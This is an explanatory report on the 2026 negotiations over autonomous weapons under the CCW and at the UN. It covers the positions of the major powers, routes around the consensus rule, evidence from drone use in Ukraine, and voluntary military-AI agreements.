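Neither version includes the other parts of a non-proliferation treaty. The December draft has no inspectorate and no list of goods for export officials to check, and it doesn't require sellers to find out who a buyer is or what the buyer intends to do. Its closest equivalent to a supplier's check is the legal review, which applies to buying a weapon as well as developing one, but the buyer's government would conduct that review.

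### The autumn of 2026

The expert group had recommended that the review conference in November endorse the draft elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Russia told the preparatory meeting that the group should remain a forum for discussion and that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Austria replied that another round of discussion would settle none of the questions the group had left open.

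In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. In the formal paper that followed, they argued that states should deal with their remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than discuss them all again first.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, then offered a slower version. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that his draft mandate of 23 October allowed two years, with 15 negotiating days in each. Its goal was still a "draft protocol", a text meant to become binding.

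On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all UN members discuss disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The General Assembly cannot order the CCW to negotiate. The resolution also referred only to "an instrument", so some of the countries that voted for it may have had a voluntary one in mind.

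A week later the United States proposed a non-binding document with a much later deadline. The table compares these proposals with what the conference adopted.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
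| Adopted in November | Instrument whose legal force is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the group's latest count. Jurist explains that the 98 include states that are only open to negotiating a binding instrument, so the count is a generous measure of support for a treaty. It is still a much more direct measure than the 163 votes in New York.

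Reuters reports that Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The parties never adopted the rules or an agenda, and could not formally review how the convention was working. Diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

They endorsed the draft elements and gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to turn them into an instrument, again "without prejudging its nature". The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The group is to consider how existing law applies, what would help states follow it, and whether they need to codify or develop it further. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Its next sessions are on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027.

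### Progress or delay?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the decision a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament after more than ten years of talks. His government described it as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty impossible.

The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for a treaty, though it thought the large majority in favour of negotiating had sent a strong signal. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, argued that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. Løvold reports that before the conference her coalition had urged states to turn down any mandate that left the result open, which it called "a meaningless waste of resources". The governments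 that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway. A diplomat from one of them told Reuters the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

The Swiss have a point. The expert group used to collect elements of a text but will now write a complete one, and a binding protocol is explicitly one possible result. The deadline is also three years before the end of the five-year mandate the United States had proposed.

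But the new mandate postpones the main disagreement without making it easier to resolve. The group must agree by consensus on the text and on what to recommend about its legal force, and the parties must then adopt any protocol by consensus. A government that refused to negotiate a binding text in 2026 can refuse again in 2028. The group will also have 20 days of formal meetings, fewer than the 30 it needed to agree on the non-binding elements. A binding protocol in 2028 would require the United States and Russia to change their minds, or at least not to object while other countries adopted a treaty that the two did not intend to join.

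The mandate may be most useful for producing a full draft, which governments could take to another forum if the CCW fails to adopt it.

### Ways around the consensus rule

Something similar happened with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the following week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force at the end of 2014.

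A General Assembly process on autonomous weapons would have other advantages. It would include every UN member, whereas about a third of them are outside the CCW. It could also cover weapons used outside armed conflict, which a CCW protocol would not. The ICRC (2026) warns in a working paper that police and other security forces might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons too, and that this would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

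Moving the negotiations to New York would not necessarily remove the consensus rule. The Arms Trade Treaty ran into trouble because the General Assembly had told the conference to work by consensus, largely to keep the United States involved. The 163 states that voted for the October resolution may not all support a new forum, since that resolution asked the CCW to act. Britain told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the work. Some governments that support negotiations in Geneva would probably abstain on moving them.

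The other route is for one government or a small group to invite willing states to negotiate a treaty. This is how the bans on mines and cluster munitions were made. After the CCW failed to agree on negotiating a cluster munitions treaty in November 2006, Norway invited interested governments to Oslo the following February, and 107 of them adopted a complete ban in May 2008. The process was fast and produced a much stronger text than the CCW would have accepted.

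| | CCW protocol | General Assembly process | Treaty among willing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the text | Any party | A large enough minority, unless the Assembly chooses consensus | Participants can usually outvote objectors |
| Who takes part | 128 parties | All UN members | Whoever accepts the invitation |
| Can it cover police use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely strength of the text | Weakest | Depends on the voting rules | Strongest |
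| Main risk | No agreement | Major powers vote against and stay out | Major powers do not attend |

The prospect of a treaty outside the CCW might also persuade reluctant governments to accept a protocol within it, where they have more influence over the wording. That threat has not worked so far, and it weakens each time the treaty's supporters accept another open-ended mandate.

### A treaty without the main producers

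The usual objection to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that it would bind only countries that were not the problem. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument from Japan's position. Russia, North Korea and Japan's ally the United States voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If none of them joined, Japan would have new obligations that did not apply to its neighbours' weapons. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if states with advanced technology helped make them.

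Recent history partly supports this objection. The General Assembly also produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, and it has not eliminated any warheads. The cluster munitions ban did have some effect in countries that had not joined it. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making the weapons, announced that it would stop, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. But the pressure on these countries did not hold in a major war. Russia used cluster munitions from the start of its invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine some from its old stocks, which Ukraine used against Russia.

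Supporters of a treaty can reply that keeping the producers in the negotiations has drawbacks too. The September text lost its ban on unpredictable weapons so that every government could accept it. A treaty weak enough for Russia to sign might change as little as a strong one that Russia ignores. Producers that stay out at first may also join later. China voted for neither the NPT nor the Arms Trade Treaty but joined the first in 1992 and the second in 2020. France, another of the five nuclear-weapon states, also stayed out of the NPT until 1992.

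The NPT is only a partial precedent, because the two largest nuclear powers belonged to it from the beginning and pressed others to join. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia or China would have no member able to apply similar pressure. Its members could still promise never to build or buy the weapons, as non-nuclear states do in Article II of the NPT, even if the producers did not promise not to sell them. This would reduce the spread of the weapons by shrinking the market, but the effect would depend less on how many countries signed than on whether they included any large buyers. New Zealand and Ireland, two of the treaty's leading supporters, import few weapons, so their promises would cost drone manufacturers far less than one from Saudi Arabia.

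## Why the major military powers oppose a binding treaty

Few of the governments whose signatures would matter most want to sign a binding treaty. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 about 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The opponents give several reasons, and some of them vote in ways that don't match what they say.

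### Where six governments stand

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It has voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and Russia (2024) objected that they pursued an "unacceptable goal". At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or bans, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). He argued that humanitarian law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. A year earlier, Vorontsov (2025) praised the expert group for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence interests" in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*.

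The United States voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against those in 2025 and 2026. Its diplomats still sound constructive in Geneva, where in September 2026 they welcomed the agreed description of autonomous weapons and suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions. They were much blunter in New York in autumn 2025, when they promised in the United States' *Explanation of vote* to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". That vote was on military AI in general, but the objection would also cover autonomous weapons. The United States prefers its own rules, such as a Pentagon directive that has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012 without banning any type of weapon.

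Israel abstained in 2024 and voted against in 2026. In a short, mild statement in September, it called the CCW the right forum and stressed that the expert group's report did not prejudge the legal form of any result.

Turkey also abstained in 2024, but it has since opposed a binding treaty in stronger terms than Russia has used. On 4 September 2026 its delegate said that the expert group's efforts should not lead to a binding instrument or become the foundation of one, according to the United Nations transcript.

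India has moved in the opposite direction from the United States. It voted against the 2023 resolution, abstained on the next one (India, 2024) and voted in favour in 2025, when it thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns (India, 2025). That vote did not endorse a treaty. In September 2026 India's ambassador asked for more time to deliberate, warned against stigmatising new technology and reminded the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". India and Pakistan had attacked each other with large numbers of drones in May 2025.

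Ukraine abstained in the 2024 UN vote, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Yet in September 2025 President Zelensky told the General Assembly that rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a country under attack can want rules for everyone and still refuse to be bound before its enemy is.

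### What China's support for a ban would cover

Of the three largest military powers, only China says it wants a treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but says states should first agree on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. China abstained on the resolutions of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

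The ban it has in mind is very narrow. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, goes back to a Chinese working paper of 2022 that lists five traits of an unacceptable weapon:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human can intervene while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It evolves by itself in ways nobody controls.

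Mako reads the list as cumulative, meaning China would ban only weapons with all five traits. The tank-hunting munition would fall outside the ban because its software stays the same during a mission, and an abort button would also exempt it. Even an old-fashioned landmine would be allowed because it never learns, although nobody can call it off and it kills whoever steps on it.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five traits, so China could sign such a ban without giving anything up. China also proposes a second tier of rules that would require "appropriate" human involvement in every other autonomous weapon. Mako thinks this would permit a person who merely supervises. One of China's two conditions was largely met in September 2026, when the expert group agreed on its description, but China abstained again the following month. China can still point out that states disagree about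 scope.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia's legal argument is that a new treaty would either repeat existing humanitarian law or prohibit lawful attacks. In its view, the law imposes the same duties whether the weapon is a shell or a drone, so using an autonomous drone where it can't meet those duties is already illegal. Russia sees no humanitarian reason to forbid the drone where it can meet them.

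The problem with general duties is that they leave a lot for each army to decide. They don't specify how many hours a drone may search before its commander's judgement is out of date, or how confident the software must be that it has found a tank. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches". The American delegate conceded that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when states should review a weapon that has been modified. The United States concludes that armies need guidance rather than new duties. But governments have added specific duties before. They wrote the protocol on blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

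"Existing law" also differs from one government to the next, whereas a treaty would at least give its members the same text. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, contains the most detailed rules on protecting civilians and requires a legal review of every new weapon. Russia, China and Ukraine have joined it, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not. Those four accept many of the same duties as customary law, which binds every state, but they judge for themselves which duties are customary. In September, for example, Turkey recorded that its consent to the expert group's text did not mean the rules in it were settled custom. India (2025) rejects any obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

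Outsiders also cannot easily check whether an army applies the law it accepts. Mako notes that China discloses very little about its weapon reviews and the other major powers share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

The argument that existing humanitarian law is sufficient may have merit for rules on use, but it barely applies to proliferation, because that law mainly governs how armies fight. A militia that buys a thousand autonomous drones has not broken the law until it uses one unlawfully.

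### Could autonomy make attacks more precise?

Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm under humanitarian law. The United States made this case more fully to the expert group in 2018. It argued that machines don't panic, tire or take revenge, and that they could wait for a clearer view because no soldier's life depends on shooting first. It also argued that a drone that corrects its course in the last seconds is less likely to miss a vehicle and hit the house beside it.

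That last benefit is real, but it comes from guidance rather than from letting the drone choose its target. Precision does not help if the weapon picks the wrong target. Recognising a tank is also much easier than recognising a combatant, because a person who looks like one may be wounded, surrendering or a farmer carrying a tool. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Blanchard writes that the technology by itself is unlikely to be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a modern battlefield.

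Settling this would require comparing how often autonomous weapons and human crews attack things they shouldn't in similar combat conditions. When armies publish any data, they publish hit rates, which count a destroyed ambulance as a success if the software was aiming at it.

The rules that campaigners want would preserve much of the potential benefit of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's proposal would ban weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict, but it would allow a predictable weapon that finds and attacks tanks away from civilians. Someone who values precision could accept that. The remaining disagreement is over whether software will ever identify people well enough that banning weapons that target them would be a mistake. A treaty could provide for a review after ten years, though campaigners who believe it violates human dignity for machines to kill people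 would not want a review.

### Drones that keep working when jammed

The major powers probably oppose a binding treaty mainly because autonomous weapons are militarily useful, and most of the evidence for that usefulness comes from Ukraine. Drone pilots tend to lose their video feed just before impact, because the drone drops behind hills and trees and comes close to the target's jammer. Losing the signal matters much less if software can finish the attack.

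Estimates of the gain vary with who made them:

| Who measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, February 2025 | Ukrainian piloted attack drones that failed to reach their target | 60–80% |
| Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew drones for Ukraine, June 2025 | His own team's sorties that hit the intended target | 43%, or 20–30% including missions called off before launch |
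| Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, March 2025 | Success rate before and after adding autonomous navigation | From 10–20% to 70–80% |

At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, 100 drones with a guidance module would score 75 hits instead of 15, so the module would be worth buying even if it made each drone four times as expensive. If the starting point is Jajcay's 43%, the same module would less than double the number of hits, which is still a large military gain but a much smaller one. None of the three compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the module, and Bondar's figures draw on people who build and use the technology.

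Better-known operations are no easier to measure. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. It reported that some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission along a planned route. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 aircraft were hit and perhaps 10 destroyed.

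In nearly all this evidence, a person had chosen the target. The drones Bondar describes mostly lock on to a vehicle the pilot has marked, and the Ukrainian planners knew which bombers they wanted to hit. The expert group's September text excludes such attacks from its description of autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on it could leave them unrestricted. Armies would no longer be able to send drones to search for targets by themselves, but the value of doing this is much less well documented.

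Defenders of autonomy can answer that the next gains will come from making drones more autonomous. A drone searching for targets behind enemy lines has no pilot to mark them, and a country short of soldiers can't give every drone its own operator. Blanchard lists greater reach, persistence and speed among the attractions, along with relief for shortages at the front. These are good reasons for armies to want the weapons, but they are forecasts. Bondar counted about 10,000 drones with AI features among the roughly two million Ukraine bought in 2024, which shows that their use was still at an early stage.

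The case is much clearer for defensive guns. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying at 270 metres a second covers that distance in six seconds. Sailors would die if a treaty banned such guns, but the main proposals would let navies keep them.

### Would rivals cheat?

An army that gave up autonomous drones would have to trust that its enemy had done the same, because inspectors can't tell from the outside of a drone whether it is autonomous. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would prefer that everyone hold back but none wants to do so alone.

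A rival can also avoid a treaty's limits without cheating, by never joining. Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine. In October 2025 the Russian official Vorontsov insisted that Ukraine must obey the treaty until the war is over, and the treaty's text supports him. A defence ministry considering a ban on autonomous weapons could reasonably take this as a warning that the ban might bind it during a war against a country that never joined.

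A treaty on autonomous weapons could reduce that risk by letting states disregard it against an enemy that broke it. Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved that right when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, which turned the protocol into a promise not to use such weapons first. With a similar clause, Ukraine could sign a treaty on autonomous weapons without being bound by it if Russia broke it.

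A clause allowing retaliation in kind would do nothing for non-proliferation, because states could retaliate that way only if they kept the weapons ready. Several great powers did stockpile gas between the world wars. The clause suits a treaty on use, where a breach might become visible and the victim can respond. Fear of cheating is therefore a strong argument against limits on possession and a weaker one against limits on use.

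### Is it too early?

At the September meeting, Singapore's delegate accepted that many states regard a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but argued that a premature one would not meet that standard and would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. India added that the technology is changing quickly and that rules should not hold back legitimate research.

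Waiting is also risky. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to control because too many people depend on it. Blinding lasers were banned at the early stage. Drone guidance is probably past that stage, but swarms that choose human targets may not be.

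Several governments also doubt that further discussion will produce the missing knowledge. The ICRC's representative told the September meeting that the open questions "can and should be resolved" within negotiations, and then called the old mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Mexico drew the same conclusion because the disagreements had shown which subjects needed rules.

This reply does not answer Singapore's point about participation, because negotiating sooner does not bring the United States or Russia in. The point about changing technology is weaker, because a treaty can state a general duty and leave the details to an annex that members update, as nuclear suppliers do with their lists. Governments can also argue indefinitely that it is "too early", and the argument would be more convincing if they named the evidence that would change their minds. China has come closest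 to doing so with its two conditions.

### New START, and the treaty that rivals did agree on

Poor relations between the powers make a binding treaty harder to reach. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump preferred to seek a new and better treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

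New START limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see and inspectors can count. If the United States and Russia could not keep those limits, they seem unlikely to agree on limits for drone software, which is harder to verify. They have also stopped exchanging data and hosting each other's inspectors, and officials without that experience will find it harder to design a new verification system.

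Distrust alone doesn't rule out a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the NPT during the Vietnam War. Seven weeks after it opened for signature in July 1968, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate delayed its vote until the following March, then approved the treaty by a wide margin.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 badly frightened the American and Soviet governments by bringing them close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Both already had all the nuclear weapons they needed, so a non-proliferation treaty didn't require either to forgo a capability it still wanted. Each also led an alliance whose members it could press to sign.

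Little of this holds for autonomous weapons. No comparable scare has involved them. The United States, China and Russia are still developing them, and none knows who will end up ahead. Russia also now makes an Iranian-designed drone and uses North Korean munitions, so it depends on some of the states that a supplier group would most want to restrain. The powers may still share a fear of accidents, of armed groups with cheap drones, and of losing control of nuclear weapons. Their existing agreements on military AI mostly cover only these concerns, and even those agreements are losing support.

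### What the powers accept instead

All the agreements in the table are political commitments, not treaties.

| Agreement | Who supports it | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, led by the United States, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including Israel and Ukraine, but not Russia, China or India | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves |
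| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Responsible use of military AI in line with international law, and further discussion |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | 61 states at the time, including the United States but not China | Appropriate human involvement, and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and prudent development of military AI |
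| REAIM summit, A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 governments attending, including Britain, France and Ukraine, but not the United States or China | Twenty principles, including human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing |

The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences. The A Coruña meeting ended on the day New START expired. The number of supporters had fallen by more than two-fifths in seventeen months, and those remaining included neither of the two leading AI powers. Reuters reported that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign.

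Biden and Xi's statement has the most obvious value, since both countries would suffer if a machine started a nuclear war. It is also the easiest promise to make, because neither wanted to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not lead to wider agreement. The following year, the United States and Russia opposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which a General Assembly committee approved by 115 votes to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

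The American-led declaration is more useful for everyday practice. An army that tested its drones, trained its crews and kept an off switch would cause fewer accidents, even if no treaty required these measures. Much of the declaration's list reappears in the expert group's September text, which suggests that voluntary standards can lead to common ones. But governments judge their own compliance, and words such as "appropriate" leave them plenty of room for interpretation.

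None of these agreements limits who may build, buy or sell an autonomous weapon, because the major powers have not offered that kind of restraint. Voluntary agreements can still restrict sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are also informal, and their members do refuse sales.

### Is treaty or no treaty a false choice?

Writing before the November conference, Blanchard blamed part of the deadlock on a "ban or bust" debate, in which a treaty counts as success and anything else as failure. Blanchard and a colleague at SIPRI had found that policymakers were weighing many more options than they mentioned in public. The policymakers differed over how restrictive the rules should be and whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. They were also considering political commitments and continuing dialogue alongside treaties.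 Some wanted one large change because they feared that a modest result would close off a better one, while others were willing to take a series of small steps.

Blanchard concludes that states may agree on more than they realise, or that their varied aims may make agreement even harder, and that nobody will know which until states are more open about what they want.

The events of autumn 2026 give some support to each possibility. All 128 parties accepted a common text once its legal force was left open, and Switzerland and Norway told the September meeting that they would consider a mix of binding and voluntary rules. But the parties all accepted the text only after its ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped.

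Turkey's statement shows a difficulty with the step-by-step approach. Supporters of the approach value a voluntary text because it might grow into law, and Turkey resists treating one as a step towards a treaty for the same reason. Governments that don't want a treaty may therefore refuse even a voluntary text, or accept one only after making sure that it won't lead to binding rules.
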